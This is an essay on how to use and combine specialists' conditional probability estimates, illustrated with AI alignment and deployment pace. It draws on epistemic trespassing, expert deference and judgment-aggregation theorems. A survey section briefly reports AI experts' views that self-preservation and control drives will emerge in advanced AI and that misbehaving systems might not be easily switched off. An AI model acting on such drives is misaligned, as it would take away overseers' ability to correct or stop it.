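Most real experts are both, but it is easy to imagine the two coming apart. Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses the example of a weather forecaster. If she is drunk, she may have all the data and still draw bad conclusions from it. If she is sober but doesn't know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds, her judgment is fine but she lacks a crucial fact. She might then put the chance of rain at 5%, which you shouldn't adopt. You should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. Elga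 calls an adviser whose conditional opinions you adopt in this way a *guru*. If P′ stands for the adviser's probabilities and X for everything relevant that you know and the adviser doesn't, the two kinds of deference are:

Adopting the adviser's opinion as it stands: P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H)

Treating the adviser as a guru: P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H|X)

The alignment researcher's 0.8 is a conditional opinion too, so anyone who adopts it relies on the researcher's judgment as well as their information. Someone could read every paper on alignment and still have no idea how much difference a slower pace would make. Similarly, a hospital clerk who has read a patient's whole file may know more about the patient than a visiting doctor does, but the doctor can better judge how worrying a fever would be.

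A good record of unconditional forecasts doesn't show that a specialist is good at judging conditional claims. Suppose one adviser gives alignment a 0.8 chance if deployment is slow and 0.5 if it is fast, while another thinks pace is irrelevant and says 0.62 either way. If slow deployment has a probability of 0.4, both advisers' unconditional forecasts are 0.62, although at most one of them is right about the effect of pace.

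It is also hard to say where an analyst's subject ends. Elga, who credits the point to Rich Thomason, notes that limiting someone's expertise to one subject is only a rough approximation, because any evidence might turn out to be relevant to, for example, the weather. A forecaster can say how likely rain is given cloud seeding, since that is meteorology. It is less clear that a forecaster can say how likely rain is given that every umbrella seller in town has doubled their prices. The sellers may have seen a forecast, or there may be a shortage of umbrellas, and a shopkeeper could probably judge which is true better than the forecaster could.

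Slow deployment resembles both cloud seeding and umbrella prices. It affects alignment directly by giving researchers more time, and judging that effect is part of an alignment researcher's job. It is also a sign of other things that affect alignment, such as a new law or a fall in AI companies' profits. Skill at judging alignment evidence doesn't include knowing how likely each of these is when deployment is slow. (One exception is a safety incident, which an alignment researcher may understand better than anyone in politics.)

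Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable. If the forecaster predicted that it would rain eggplants, you would conclude that something was wrong with her. This safeguard doesn't help much in the extended example, where one researcher reports 0.8 and a more cynical one reports 0.6 because of a mistaken belief about politics. Neither number looks absurd, so an outsider has no reason to suspect the 0.6.

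### Adopting the number without the reasons

Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, works out what a non-expert should do with an expert's conditional estimate. In his example, Eva has a family history of ovarian cancer and believes that her own lifetime risk is about 4%. A doctor tells her that the risk is about 23% for people with a certain genetic mutation, which one person in a thousand has, and that hers is still about 4% if she doesn't have it. Eva adopts both conditional estimates and recalculates:

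0.001 × 0.23 + 0.999 × 0.04 ≈ 0.0402

Her overall risk barely changes until she gets her test results.

This procedure, called *Adams conditioning*, is correct if two requirements are met. First, the expert's report must not change the probability of the condition. Eva has learned what the mutation would mean for her, but nothing about whether she has it. Second, her other beliefs given each combination of outcomes, such as having both the mutation and the cancer, must stay the same.

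Both conditions can fail for AI. An alignment researcher might give a surprisingly low P(A|S) because they have heard about a serious accident, which would both slow deployment and suggest that alignment is difficult. Someone who realised this was the reason should also raise their probability of slow deployment.

A failure of the second condition is harder to notice. In the extended example, the researcher's 0.8 is an average of 0.9 with strong regulation and 0.5 without it. If the person adopting the 0.8 already believes that regulation makes no difference once deployment pace is known, Adams conditioning changes P(A|S) but not that belief, so they end up with 0.8 whether or not there is regulation. They will therefore underestimate the effect of the law, even though they have adopted the researcher's number.

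### Epistemic trespassing

It is also unclear whether the researcher should have given the estimate at all. Ballantyne calls it *epistemic trespassing* when experts pass judgment in a field where they lack expertise. His first example is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer and the common cold. Medical researchers tested the idea and found that it didn't work.

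Ballantyne thinks that ordinary researchers trespass too, mostly without noticing, when they answer hybridized questions. He defines a field as a set of questions, and a hybridized question as one that two or more fields share. An expert in only one of those fields may lack the evidence of the others, their skills, or both. In Hall's terms, missing evidence makes someone a worse database expert, and missing skills make them a worse analyst.

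Ballantyne's case for lower confidence doesn't depend on showing that the trespasser is wrong. It goes roughly like this:

1. I have reached a conclusion on a question that two fields share.
2. I know that the other field has relevant evidence or skills that I lack.
3. Reaching a conclusion without them isn't a reliable way to answer the question.
4. So I have a reason to be less confident, even if I can't find a mistake in my reasoning.

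One might object that people often reasonably ignore relevant evidence. For example, a mechanic with a reliable five-minute test for an engine fault doesn't have to run a second test that takes hours. Ballantyne replies that the mechanic has good reason to think the first test is enough, while someone who knows that a question is hybridized has good reason to think their own field is not enough.

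He accepts that a trespasser may have a defence, and considers three. Each could apply to an alignment researcher asked about slow deployment.

- *The other field has nothing relevant to add.* Nobody needs to study astrology before rejecting it. Ballantyne warns that people tend to be too quick to dismiss fields they don't know. The alignment researcher could use this defence if the reason for slow deployment made no difference to alignment, as in the original worked example.
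- *My own field's evidence is conclusive.* Ballantyne asks why, in that case, the experts are still arguing. But a researcher with overwhelming evidence that alignment was impossible at any speed could answer without knowing any politics, because every cause of slow deployment would lead to the same result.
- *My skills transfer to the other field.* This sometimes happens. In an experiment from 1908, which other researchers repeated in 1941, schoolboys shot at an underwater target. After the experimenters changed its depth, the boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit it. But psychologists have also found that skills often fail to transfer and that people don't notice when this happens. Even a successful transfer provides only the skills, and the trespasser still needs the other field's evidence.

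Trespassers without a defence can either learn the other field or stop giving confident answers to the shared question. When scientists claimed to have shown that free will is an illusion, the philosopher Al Mele learned enough of the science to assess the claim. Ballantyne thinks this is unusual.

### Is the conditional question hybridized?

In a footnote, Ballantyne suggests an easier way to avoid trespassing on another field. Experts can say what follows if that field establishes some claim, without taking a view on the claim itself. He treats such statements, at least for the purposes of his argument, as belonging to the expert's own field. If that is right, an alignment researcher who says "0.8 if deployment is slow" isn't trespassing.

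But one of Ballantyne's own examples makes this doubtful. Metaphysicians worried about trespassing might stop asking whether people are free and ask only whether freedom is compatible with determinism. That is close to a conditional question, since it asks whether people could be free if determinism were true. Ballantyne points out that even this narrower question now draws on experiments about people's intuitions and on the philosophy of science. When a question is conditional, specialists can answer it without deciding whether the condition is true, but they may still need another field to work out what would follow from it.

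A conditional question is more likely to be hybridized if it asks for a probability. To answer "how likely is alignment, given this regulation?", a researcher has to assume the regulation is in place and adjust their other beliefs to fit. That means considering whether companies would comply, what they would do with the extra time, and what can be inferred about recent accidents from the law's existence. By Ballantyne's definition, the question is hybridized if these things affect alignment and judging them takes evidence or skills from another field. That seems to be true of most AI laws anyone would want to ask about.

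Specialists who answer are not necessarily going beyond their expertise. A researcher who says "0.9 if there is strong regulation and 0.5 if there isn't" has made a much smaller political judgment than one who says "0.8 if deployment is slow". The first researcher still needs to know what strong regulation would involve, but not how likely it is.

Ballantyne's advice to be less confident is also hard to apply to a probability. A person who firmly believes something can believe it less firmly, but it isn't clear whether a researcher who doubts their own 0.8 should move to 0.7, 0.5, or even 0.9. It makes more sense to give a range, or to keep the 0.8 and explain what it depends on.

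### Abuse of authority

DiPaolo (2022) thinks that Ballantyne has not fully explained what is wrong with trespassing. Ballantyne's argument for lower confidence applies to people who recognise that they are trespassing, but many trespassers, probably including Pauling, never admit it. DiPaolo also wants an explanation in which the trespasser's expertise matters. A plumber with strong views on vitamin C may make the same mistakes as Pauling about the evidence, but few people will change their treatment on the plumber's word. On DiPaolo's account, trespassers do wrong by abusing their authority, using trust earned in one field to support their claims in another.

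This diagnosis seems more useful for conditional estimates. If the cynical researcher follows Ballantyne's advice and becomes less sure of the 0.6 but still reports it, readers will give a political guess the authority of alignment research. But if they say "0.9 with strong regulation, 0.5 without it, and I'm guessing that regulation has a 0.25 chance if deployment is slow", they haven't abused anyone's trust. A policy specialist can replace the 0.25 with 0.75 and get the right answer.

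"Abuse" may be too harsh a word for a specialist who only answers the question they were asked. An economist who asks an alignment researcher for the conditional probability P(A|S) and publishes the answer as a technical finding is at least as responsible for the mistake.

Courts have a similar problem with expert witnesses. According to *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022), witnesses who stray outside their field don't avoid trespassing by adding that they aren't speaking as experts. A specialist who begins an estimate with "if" may not avoid it either. Readers can easily remember the 0.8 and forget the condition, and they are even less likely to ask what the researcher assumed about the condition's causes.

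The person who receives the estimates can trespass too. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* gives the example of experts on the evolution of viruses, who typically can't judge whether a lockdown does more good than harm. It argues that outsiders who try to decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust are doing something very similar to trespassing, because they usually lack the knowledge to apply criteria such as bias reliably. An economist choosing between the estimates of 0.8 and 0.6 would be in this position, and might wrongly conclude that one researcher knew less about alignment.

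### In defence of trespassers

*Friend or Foe?* (2024) argues that some major scientific discoveries depended on experts who trespassed outside their own fields. It also argues that a wholly negative view of trespassing would cast doubt on interdisciplinary fields, which rely on experts from several areas.

In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith asks who decides where the boundaries of expertise are. Experts in a field mostly certify one another, and Smith thinks some groups of experts, including a once-dominant school of macroeconomists, claimed expertise they didn't have. He also describes a study in which hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested ways to make safety gear more comfortable. Each group was better at thinking of novel solutions for the other groups' fields than for its own.

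The study shows that outsiders can be good at producing ideas, but that is a different skill from estimating probabilities. A manufacturer can test a skater's idea for a roofer's harness and discard it if it fails, but nobody can test a probability estimate of 0.8 this way before using it.

Smith's question about boundaries is harder to dismiss, because it isn't obvious who the expert is on what AI companies would do with an extra year. An alignment researcher who has worked at one may know more about this than a political scientist who has studied regulation in other industries. If so, the researcher is speaking within their expertise, although the same experience wouldn't help them much in predicting when legislatures pass laws.

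Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, take a position between Ballantyne and the defenders of trespassing. They think trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but that this isn't enough to justify trespassing. A trespasser also needs a good sense of how and to whom to defer, which includes taking the other field's opinions and debates very seriously. An alignment researcher who followed this advice would ask a policy specialist how likely strong regulation is if deployment is slow, instead of guessing.

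### Knowing enough to understand the condition

The best reply on the specialist's behalf is that they only have to understand the condition, not be an expert on it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish *contributory expertise*, the ability to do a field's work, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. People acquire interactional expertise by talking with practitioners over a long time, and reading alone isn't enough.

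Collins learned about gravitational-wave physics by studying physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. In a test published in 2006, he and one of these physicists answered the same technical questions, and nine other researchers in the field tried to identify the real physicist. Seven couldn't decide and two chose Collins. He had never done research in the field, but he understood it well enough to reason about unfamiliar questions.

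This is good evidence that a specialist can understand a condition from another field. An alignment researcher who had spent years talking to regulators could probably picture a licensing law accurately and say what it would mean for alignment. It is less clear whether they could say how likely such a law would be if deployment were slow. Someone with interactional expertise can learn what a field agrees on, but policy specialists may not agree on why legislatures pass AI laws.

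The researcher's knowledge of politics doesn't have to be perfect, though. In the extended example, if w is the probability of strong regulation given slow deployment, then

P(A|S) = 0.9w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.4w

The correct w is 0.75. To get P(A|S) within five percentage points, the researcher needs to estimate w at between 0.625 and 0.875, which someone with a reasonable knowledge of politics might manage.

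### How well technical specialists know a neighbouring field

Even closely related specialties can have little contact. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* measured how familiar AI experts were with specific concepts. Severin Field, who ran the survey, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 111 respondents, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

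| Concept | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| *AI safety* | | |
| Alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
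| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| *Machine learning* | | |
| Logistic regression | A standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way of representing how many variables depend on one another | 41% |

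(The survey's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.)

Some of this unfamiliarity is not due to boundaries between fields, since about 40% of respondents also knew little or nothing about the two harder machine learning concepts. But respondents were 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to be unfamiliar with scalable oversight and instrumental convergence than with empirical risk minimisation, which the survey rated as about equally specialised.

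People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63% of respondents had little or no familiarity with instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems. But interactional expertise is largely fluency in a field's language, which many respondents evidently lacked here.

Respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well were less likely than the others to agree that people can always just turn off an AI system that behaves badly (15% compared with 41%). Knowledge of safety research may have changed their minds, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to read it, but the survey can't distinguish these explanations.

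The survey's response rate was about 10%, so the sample may not be representative. If people interested in AI safety were more likely to reply, AI experts in general know even less about it than these figures suggest. The survey included only about ten safety researchers and didn't test anyone's knowledge of politics or economics, so it provides no direct evidence of how well an alignment researcher would understand an AI law. But machine learning and AI safety researchers often share conferences and employers, so it would be surprising if alignment researchers knew policy better than machine learning researchers know alignment.

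### When to adopt a conditional estimate

An outsider can reasonably adopt a specialist's conditional estimate if the following are true:

- The specialist is good at judging what evidence supports, as well as being well informed. One way to check is to ask how the estimate would change if some further fact came to light, and see whether other specialists find the reasons convincing.
- Both of them mean the same thing by the condition, including how long a delay counts as slow deployment.
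- The cause of the condition makes little difference to the outcome, or the question specifies the cause, or the specialist states how likely they think each cause is.
- The outsider has no relevant information that the specialist lacks. If the outsider knows that a law followed an accident, they should ask for an estimate that takes the accident into account, just as the person seeding the clouds should ask for the chance of rain given the seeding.
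- The specialist's answer isn't itself evidence about whether the condition will come true. If it is, the outsider has to revise the probability of the condition too.

An outsider can check most of these without understanding alignment research, but the third is difficult because someone has to notice that the cause might matter. In the extended example, the researcher's separate figures of 0.9 and 0.5 pass this test for regulation, but the 0.8 alone does not. An outsider who knows that the researcher assumed a 0.75 chance of strong regulation, and has confirmed that figure with a policy specialist, can use the 0.8 to forecast whether alignment will succeed, but not to estimate what the regulation would achieve.

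## How specialists' answers can contradict one another when combined

Estimates that pass all these tests individually can still add up to something nobody believes. Suppose an economist and an alignment researcher each estimate how likely fast deployment is, and how likely alignment is to fail if deployment is fast. (These numbers are separate from the worked example's.)

- The economist says 0.9 and 0.1. Deployment will almost certainly be fast, but alignment will probably succeed anyway.
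- The alignment researcher says 0.1 and 0.9. Fast deployment would be very dangerous, but it probably won't happen.

The economist and the alignment researcher both put the chance of fast deployment followed by failure at 9%. But the reason to ask specialists is to use each one's answer about their own field. Multiplying the economist's 90% for fast deployment by the alignment researcher's 90% for failure gives 81%.

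Averaging doesn't get around the problem. The two best-studied ways of averaging experts' probabilities, according to *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013), are the *linear pool* and the *logarithmic pool*. The linear pool takes the ordinary average of the experts' probabilities for each combination of outcomes. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric average and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here is what they give, if the two specialists agree about what happens when deployment is slow:

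| Method | Fast deployment | Failure if fast | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each specialist's answer in their own field | 0.9 | 0.9 | 81% |
| Average of the two answers to each question | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.375 | 0.5 | 19% |
| Linear pool | 0.5 | 0.18 | 9% |

Only the linear pool preserves the 9% estimate that both specialists share, and it does so by giving very little weight to the alignment researcher's answer about alignment. The pool weights each specialist's conditional estimate by how likely that specialist thinks the condition is. The researcher doubts that deployment will be fast, so their 0.9 counts for only a ninth as much as the economist's 0.1, and the pooled estimate is 0.18, close to the economist's.

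### The theorem on expert rights

Dietrich and List (2007), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, proved that a conflict of this kind is very hard to avoid. They work with yes-or-no judgments instead of probabilities, and their example is a committee that has to judge three propositions:

- *a*: Carbon dioxide emissions are above a critical threshold.
- *a → b*: If emissions are above the threshold, there will be global warming.
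- *b*: There will be global warming.

Half of the members are experts on *a* and the other half on *a → b*. They judge as follows:

| Proposition | Half with expertise on *a* | Half with expertise on *a → b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Accept | Reject |
| *a → b* | Reject | Accept |
| *b* | Reject | Reject |

Each member's own views are consistent. If the committee trusts each half of its members on their own subject, it accepts *a* and *a → b*, and *b* follows. But every member thinks *b* is false.

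In the general result, the *agenda* is the set of propositions the group has to judge, together with their negations. A member has an *expert right* over a proposition if the group accepts it whenever that member does and rejects it whenever that member does. Under the *unanimity principle*, the group accepts anything all its members accept.

The fourth definition concerns links between propositions. Two propositions are linked if a group could accept either one (or its negation) alongside certain other propositions on the agenda, but couldn't accept both alongside them. In the example, "*b* is false" is compatible with *a* and with *a → b*, but not with both together. An agenda is *connected* if every pair of its propositions is linked in this way.

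Dietrich and List's theorem is that if the agenda is connected, no procedure can do all of the following:

1. accept any combination of views from the members, as long as each member's views are complete and consistent;
2. give expert rights to at least two members;
3. respect the unanimity principle;
4. always produce consistent judgments for the group.

The proof generalises the example. It takes one proposition from each of two experts' fields, and a set of further propositions that is consistent with either one but not with both. Each expert accepts their own proposition and all the further ones, and everyone else can side with either expert. Each person's view is consistent, so the procedure has to allow it as an input. The expert rights then commit the group to both experts' propositions, and unanimity commits it to the further ones, which is a contradiction.

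The theorem means that nobody can design a procedure that rules the contradiction out in advance. It doesn't imply that specialists will often contradict each other, since some groups will agree. The result still holds if the rights are weaker and belong to groups of experts, even if a group has a say only when its members are unanimous. It also holds when only some pairs of propositions on the agenda are linked, as long as the experts have rights over linked propositions.

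In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen showed a version of this problem, in which giving people rights over their private affairs can conflict with respecting preferences that everyone shares. *Expert Classification Aggregation* (2024) has a similar result for experts who sort objects into categories.

### The same conflict with probabilities

One might hope that probabilities, which allow for compromise, would be more forgiving. They aren't. Herzberg (2014), in *Respect for experts or respect for unanimity?*, extended the theorem to groups that combine probabilities. He discusses two ways to avoid the conflict: consider only cases where the experts' rights can't clash, or only agendas where some of the issues are independent of one another. (A journal version appeared in 2017, and Herzberg published a corrigendum to it in 2021.)

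A related result shows that, under certain conditions, a group can't compromise by giving each specialist extra weight in their own field. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, consider groups that first settle the probabilities of certain basic events, called *premises*, and then work out everything else from those. They assume that the group's probability for a premise depends only on the members' probabilities for that premise, and that the group is certain whenever all its members are. If the premises are closely enough connected, the group's probability for each one must be a weighted average of the members' probabilities, with the same weights for every premise. An economist with 80% of the weight on deployment would then also have 80% of the weight on alignment.

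The group can avoid this by choosing premises that are logically independent. In practice, that means leaving out the conclusion, so members' opinions about it don't count directly, even if they are unanimous.

### Deferring, abstaining and separating the fields

Dietrich and List describe three situations in which expert rights and unanimity are compatible.

Specialists' answers can't contradict what the group agrees on if one member adopts every other expert's judgments in that expert's field. This member's views are consistent, and they include all the expert judgments and everything the group agrees on. In the opening example, an economist who adopted the alignment researcher's 0.9 would also calculate 81%, so the group would no longer agree on 9%. But with several experts, deference can fail if their judgments are already inconsistent with one another, because nobody could consistently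 adopt them all.

**Someone abstains.** A member can instead hold no views that could conflict with what the other experts might say about their own fields. An economist with no opinion on alignment could say only that the chance of fast deployment followed by failure is between 0 and 90%. The alignment researcher, with no opinion on deployment, would give the same range, and 81% falls within it. The three specialists in the worked example used this method by answering only their own questions, so the 62% didn't conflict with anyone's stated view. But if an expert also abstains on a question in their own field, the group has no answer to it.

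Dietrich and List illustrate unconnected fields of expertise with people who each live on their own Robinson Crusoe island and have rights only over what happens there. They think such cases are rare, and a composite question about AI can't be one, because its answer connects the experts' fields.

Rights could also lapse when they lead to a contradiction. Marcoci and Nguyen (2020) found a similar impossibility in scientific collaborations that defer to each discipline's experts, such as the search for gravitational waves. In *Scientific Consensus Without Inconsistency*, they propose that experts whose beliefs conflict should waive their expert status, which guarantees that the group remains consistent. In the opening example, that would probably mean settling for 9% and discarding the two best-informed numbers. Consistency matters, but the 9% would be of little use to a legislator if it were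 wrong.

### When dividing the judgments gets closer to the truth

Dietrich and List leave open whether expert rights or unanimity is better at reaching true conclusions, because that depends on how competent people are inside and outside their fields. In *Group knowledge and group rationality*, List compares several procedures by this standard. In his *distributed premise-based procedure*, the group divides into teams of specialists, one for each premise. Each team takes a majority vote on its premise, and the group derives the conclusion from the results without voting on it.

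Voting on premises helps because people are usually worse at recognising a true conclusion than at recognising any one of its premises. Suppose a conclusion is true only if two premises are both true, and each person is right about each premise 60% of the time. If the conclusion is true, each person will accept both premises only 36% of the time, so a large group that votes on the conclusion will almost certainly reject it. If the same people vote on each premise instead, the majority will almost certainly be right about both, provided that their errors are independent.

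To recognise a true conclusion more often than not, a person needs to be at least 71% accurate on each premise if there are two, or 79% if there are three. Carlsmith's argument has six premises, which would require 89% accuracy on each. This is a reason not to give too much weight to the fact that many people reject the conclusion of a long argument.

Specialising has a cost, since fewer people vote on each premise and their individual errors are less likely to cancel out. List calculated how accurate specialists must be to make up for this:

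| Accuracy without specialising | Needed with two premises (50 people) | Needed with three (51 people) | Needed with four (52 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.9% |
| 60% | 63.9% | 66.8% | 69.2% |
| 75% | 83.2% | 87.8% | 91.0% |

The required improvement is small if people start out only slightly better than chance, but larger if they start out fairly accurate, because a big group of such people is hard to outperform.

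These figures assume that people make errors independently. Alignment researchers read the same papers and talk to one another, so 50 of them may not be much more reliable than 25. That strengthens the case for specialising, since the group loses less reliability by splitting into smaller teams, but it also means that no team can count on its errors cancelling out.

The result of this procedure can depend on who the specialists are. List gives an example with three experts on air pollution, who judge whether particle levels are high, whether high levels cause disease, and whether residents are therefore at risk. The first expert accepts both premises, the second accepts only that levels are high, and the third accepts only that high levels cause disease. If the first expert decides whether levels are high and the second decides whether high levels cause disease, the group rejects the disease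 premise. If the third expert decides the disease premise instead, the group accepts both premises and concludes that residents are at risk.

Most specialists also don't deserve an absolute right to decide their own question. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, consider a hiring committee that will offer Alice a job only if two of her papers are excellent. One professor, the specialist, has spent all day on the first paper and thinks it is excellent. Two others have divided their day between both papers and think the first isn't. The most accurate rule gives each person a weight of log(x / (1 − x)), where x is their chance of being right. If the other two are each right 60% of the time, the specialist should outvote them only if the specialist is right more than 69% of the time. That threshold rises to about 84% if they are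 each right 70% of the time.

The same weights can be used to work out when it makes sense to overrule a unanimous conclusion. In the carbon dioxide example, with one expert in each field, we can treat *a → b* as a claim about a physical mechanism that could be true or false whatever emissions are, and assume that there will be global warming only if both *a* and *a → b* are true. We also assume that each claim has an independent 50% chance of being true before anyone gives an opinion, and that people are 60% accurate outside their own field.

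| Accuracy in own field | Chance that each premise is true | Chance of global warming |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 67% | 44% |
| 90% | 86% | 73% |

In both rows, both experts reject global warming, while expert rights would commit the group to the opposite conclusion. The experts are probably correct if they are 75% accurate in their own fields, but probably wrong if they are 90% accurate. Whether to respect unanimity therefore depends on how much more accurate specialists are inside their field than outside it, and nobody has measured this for AI.

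### Agreement for opposite reasons

Economists and philosophers call agreement *spurious* when people reach the same conclusion from premises they disagree about. In *Collective Wisdom*, List gives an example from Jon Elster. In 1789 the French Constituent Assembly debated whether to have one legislative chamber or two. The reactionaries wanted to destabilise the regime and thought a second chamber would stabilise it, so they opposed one. The radicals wanted to stabilise the regime but thought a second chamber would destabilise it, so they opposed it too. Only the moderates, who wanted stability and expected a second chamber to provide it, were in favour. The proposal lost, although about two-thirds of the Assembly wanted stability and about two-thirds believed a second chamber would bring it.

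The agreement on 9% in the opening example seems just as spurious. It depends on the economist's 0.1 for alignment failing and the researcher's 0.1 for fast deployment, and each is an amateur guess about the other's field. If the two specialists talked and deferred to each other's expertise, they would both abandon the 9%, so overruling it isn't a fault in this case.

Asking specialists for probability ranges instead of single numbers doesn't necessarily prevent spurious agreement. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes two politicians with opposed ideologies who accept the same range of probabilities for an uncertain event, 0.2 to 0.8. They can still agree on a policy for conflicting reasons, because they want different things and rely on different probabilities within that range.

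But sometimes a shared conclusion deserves more weight than the premises. The economist may have started from the 9%, perhaps after looking at how often societies have failed to control a technology they adopted quickly, and worked backwards. Someone confident in 9% overall and 0.9 for fast deployment has to give 0.1 for failure. That 0.1 would follow from evidence about the combined event, not from an amateur guess about alignment. If the researcher had independent evidence of the same kind, their agreement on 9% would be a good reason to doubt the 81%.

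The researcher's 0.1 for fast deployment might also be well informed. Someone who works at an AI company may know something the economist doesn't, such as that the company is planning a long delay. An outsider who accepts only the economist's answer about deployment loses that information.

### When the 81% is unreliable

The 81% may be wrong even if the 9% is worthless, because its two factors can refer to different futures. The researcher thinks fast deployment is unlikely, so when asked to assume it, they may imagine that something has gone badly wrong, such as companies ignoring obvious warnings. The economist expects fast deployment and probably thinks of it as ordinary competition.

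Suppose the researcher and the economist would both accept a failure probability of 0.95 if fast deployment is reckless and 0.45 if it is ordinary. The researcher thinks fast deployment, if it happens, has a 0.9 chance of being reckless, while the economist puts that chance at 0.1.

Researcher's weights: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.9

Economist's weights: 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.5

Judging what kind of fast deployment to expect is mostly the economist's job. With the economist's weights, the combined answer is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%, not 81%. The economist's original 0.1 chance of failure was still far too low, but so was the researcher's estimate of the chance that fast deployment would be ordinary.

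This kind of mismatch is especially likely when specialists disagree about how probable the condition is, because a specialist who finds it surprising has to invent an explanation for it. If one specialist gives a condition a 0.9 chance and another gives it 0.1, it is worth asking both what they think would bring it about before multiplying their probabilities.

### Links that run both ways

Specialists can also contradict each other when they estimate the same link in opposite directions. In the worked example, the alignment researcher gives P(A|S) = 0.8 and P(A|not S) = 0.5, so slow deployment and successful alignment tend to go together. A policy specialist might think that visible trouble with alignment makes companies and governments slow down, and so give P(S|A) = 0.3 and P(S|not A) = 0.5, which contradicts the alignment researcher's answers by making slow deployment less likely when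 alignment succeeds.

No joint distribution fits all four numbers, even though both arguments are plausible and feedback of this kind already happens in the AI industry. The *odds ratio* shows why. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), and the odds ratio is the odds when the condition holds divided by the odds when it doesn't.

Alignment researcher: (0.8 / 0.2) / (0.5 / 0.5) = 4

Policy specialist: (0.3 / 0.7) / (0.5 / 0.5) ≈ 0.43

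In any joint distribution, both calculations come to

[P(A and S) × P(not A and not S)] / [P(A and not S) × P(not A and S)]

Swapping A and S leaves this expression unchanged, so the two specialists' odds ratios must be equal for their answers to be consistent. An odds ratio above 1 means that slow deployment and success each make the other more likely, and one below 1 means that each makes the other less likely. The specialists therefore contradict each other if one's ratio is above 1 and the other's is below 1.

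The mistake is easy to miss if one looks only at the overall probabilities, because these can converge even when the specialists disagree about how S and A are related. With the economist's P(S) = 0.4, the alignment researcher's numbers give P(A) = 0.62. The policy specialist's numbers then give a new P(S) of 0.376, which changes P(A) to 0.613, and after a few more rounds the figures settle at about P(S) = 0.377 and P(A) = 0.613. At these values, the chance of slow deployment and success together is 0.377 × 0.8 = 30% by the alignment researcher's numbers, but 0.613 × 0.3 = 18% by the policy specialist's.

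Matching odds ratios aren't quite enough either. If the policy specialist had said P(S|A) = 0.8 and P(S|not A) = 0.5, both odds ratios would be 4, and exactly one joint distribution would fit. In that distribution P(S) is 0.71, which contradicts the economist's 0.4, although nobody asked the other two specialists for the overall chance of slow deployment. The numbers that fit all the original answers are P(S|A) = 0.52 and P(S|not A) = 0.21. A policy specialist couldn't have found these without knowing the alignment researcher's answers. (Some modelling systems prevent the problem by fixing an order for the questions, so that nobody estimates a link backwards.)

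Small mismatches are less of a worry. If one specialist's answers gave an odds ratio of 4 and another's gave 3, the difference could easily come from rounding, and some kind of average would do. But if the ratios fall on opposite sides of 1, the specialists are probably answering different questions.

### Dating the variables

In this case, the two specialists are referring to different times. Whether alignment has succeeded by the time it matters can't affect how fast companies deployed AI beforehand, so the policy specialist must have been thinking of how alignment appears to be going at some earlier point. The alignment researcher had in mind slow deployment that comes before the research it helps, while the policy specialist expects companies to slow down after trouble with alignment.

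Giving each variable a date removes the contradiction. With two periods, the order of events is:

1. Deployment in the first period is slow or fast.
2. By the end of that period, alignment is on track or in visible trouble.
3. Deployment in the second period is slow or fast, partly in response.
4. Alignment finally succeeds or fails.

Both specialists can now be right. Suppose the alignment researcher gives alignment a 0.8 chance of being on track after slow deployment in the first period and a 0.5 chance after fast deployment. Suppose also that the policy specialist gives slow deployment in the second period a 0.3 chance if alignment is on track and a 0.5 chance if it is in trouble. Given the economist's 0.4 chance of slow deployment in the first period, alignment has a 0.62 chance of being on track, and deployment in the second period has a 0.376 chance of being slow.

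The last step needs four new numbers, which only an alignment researcher could supply. Here are some invented ones:

| State of alignment | Second-period deployment | Chance of this combination | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| On track | Slow | 0.186 | 0.95 |
| On track | Fast | 0.434 | 0.8 |
| In trouble | Slow | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| In trouble | Fast | 0.19 | 0.2 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives a 66% chance of success. The dated version also shows how much the feedback matters. If visible trouble led to slow deployment 90% of the time instead of 50%, the chance of success would rise to 70%.

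The model can also separate the effect of slowing down from the reasons for it. In it, alignment succeeds 72% of the time when deployment in the second period is slow and 62% when it is fast, a difference of 10 points. But slow deployment is more common when alignment is in trouble, which hides part of the benefit. If someone imposed the pace of deployment in that period, the chance of success would be 78% with slow deployment and 57% with fast, a difference of 21 points.

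The price is more questions. A model with one period needs three numbers for deployment and alignment. With two periods, the full joint distribution needs 15, because what happens at each step could depend on everything before it. The example got by with nine by assuming that second-period deployment depends only on the state of alignment, and that final success depends only on that state and second-period deployment. Further periods of the same kind add six numbers each:

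| Periods | Full joint distribution | With these assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 15 | 9 |
| 3 | 63 | 15 |
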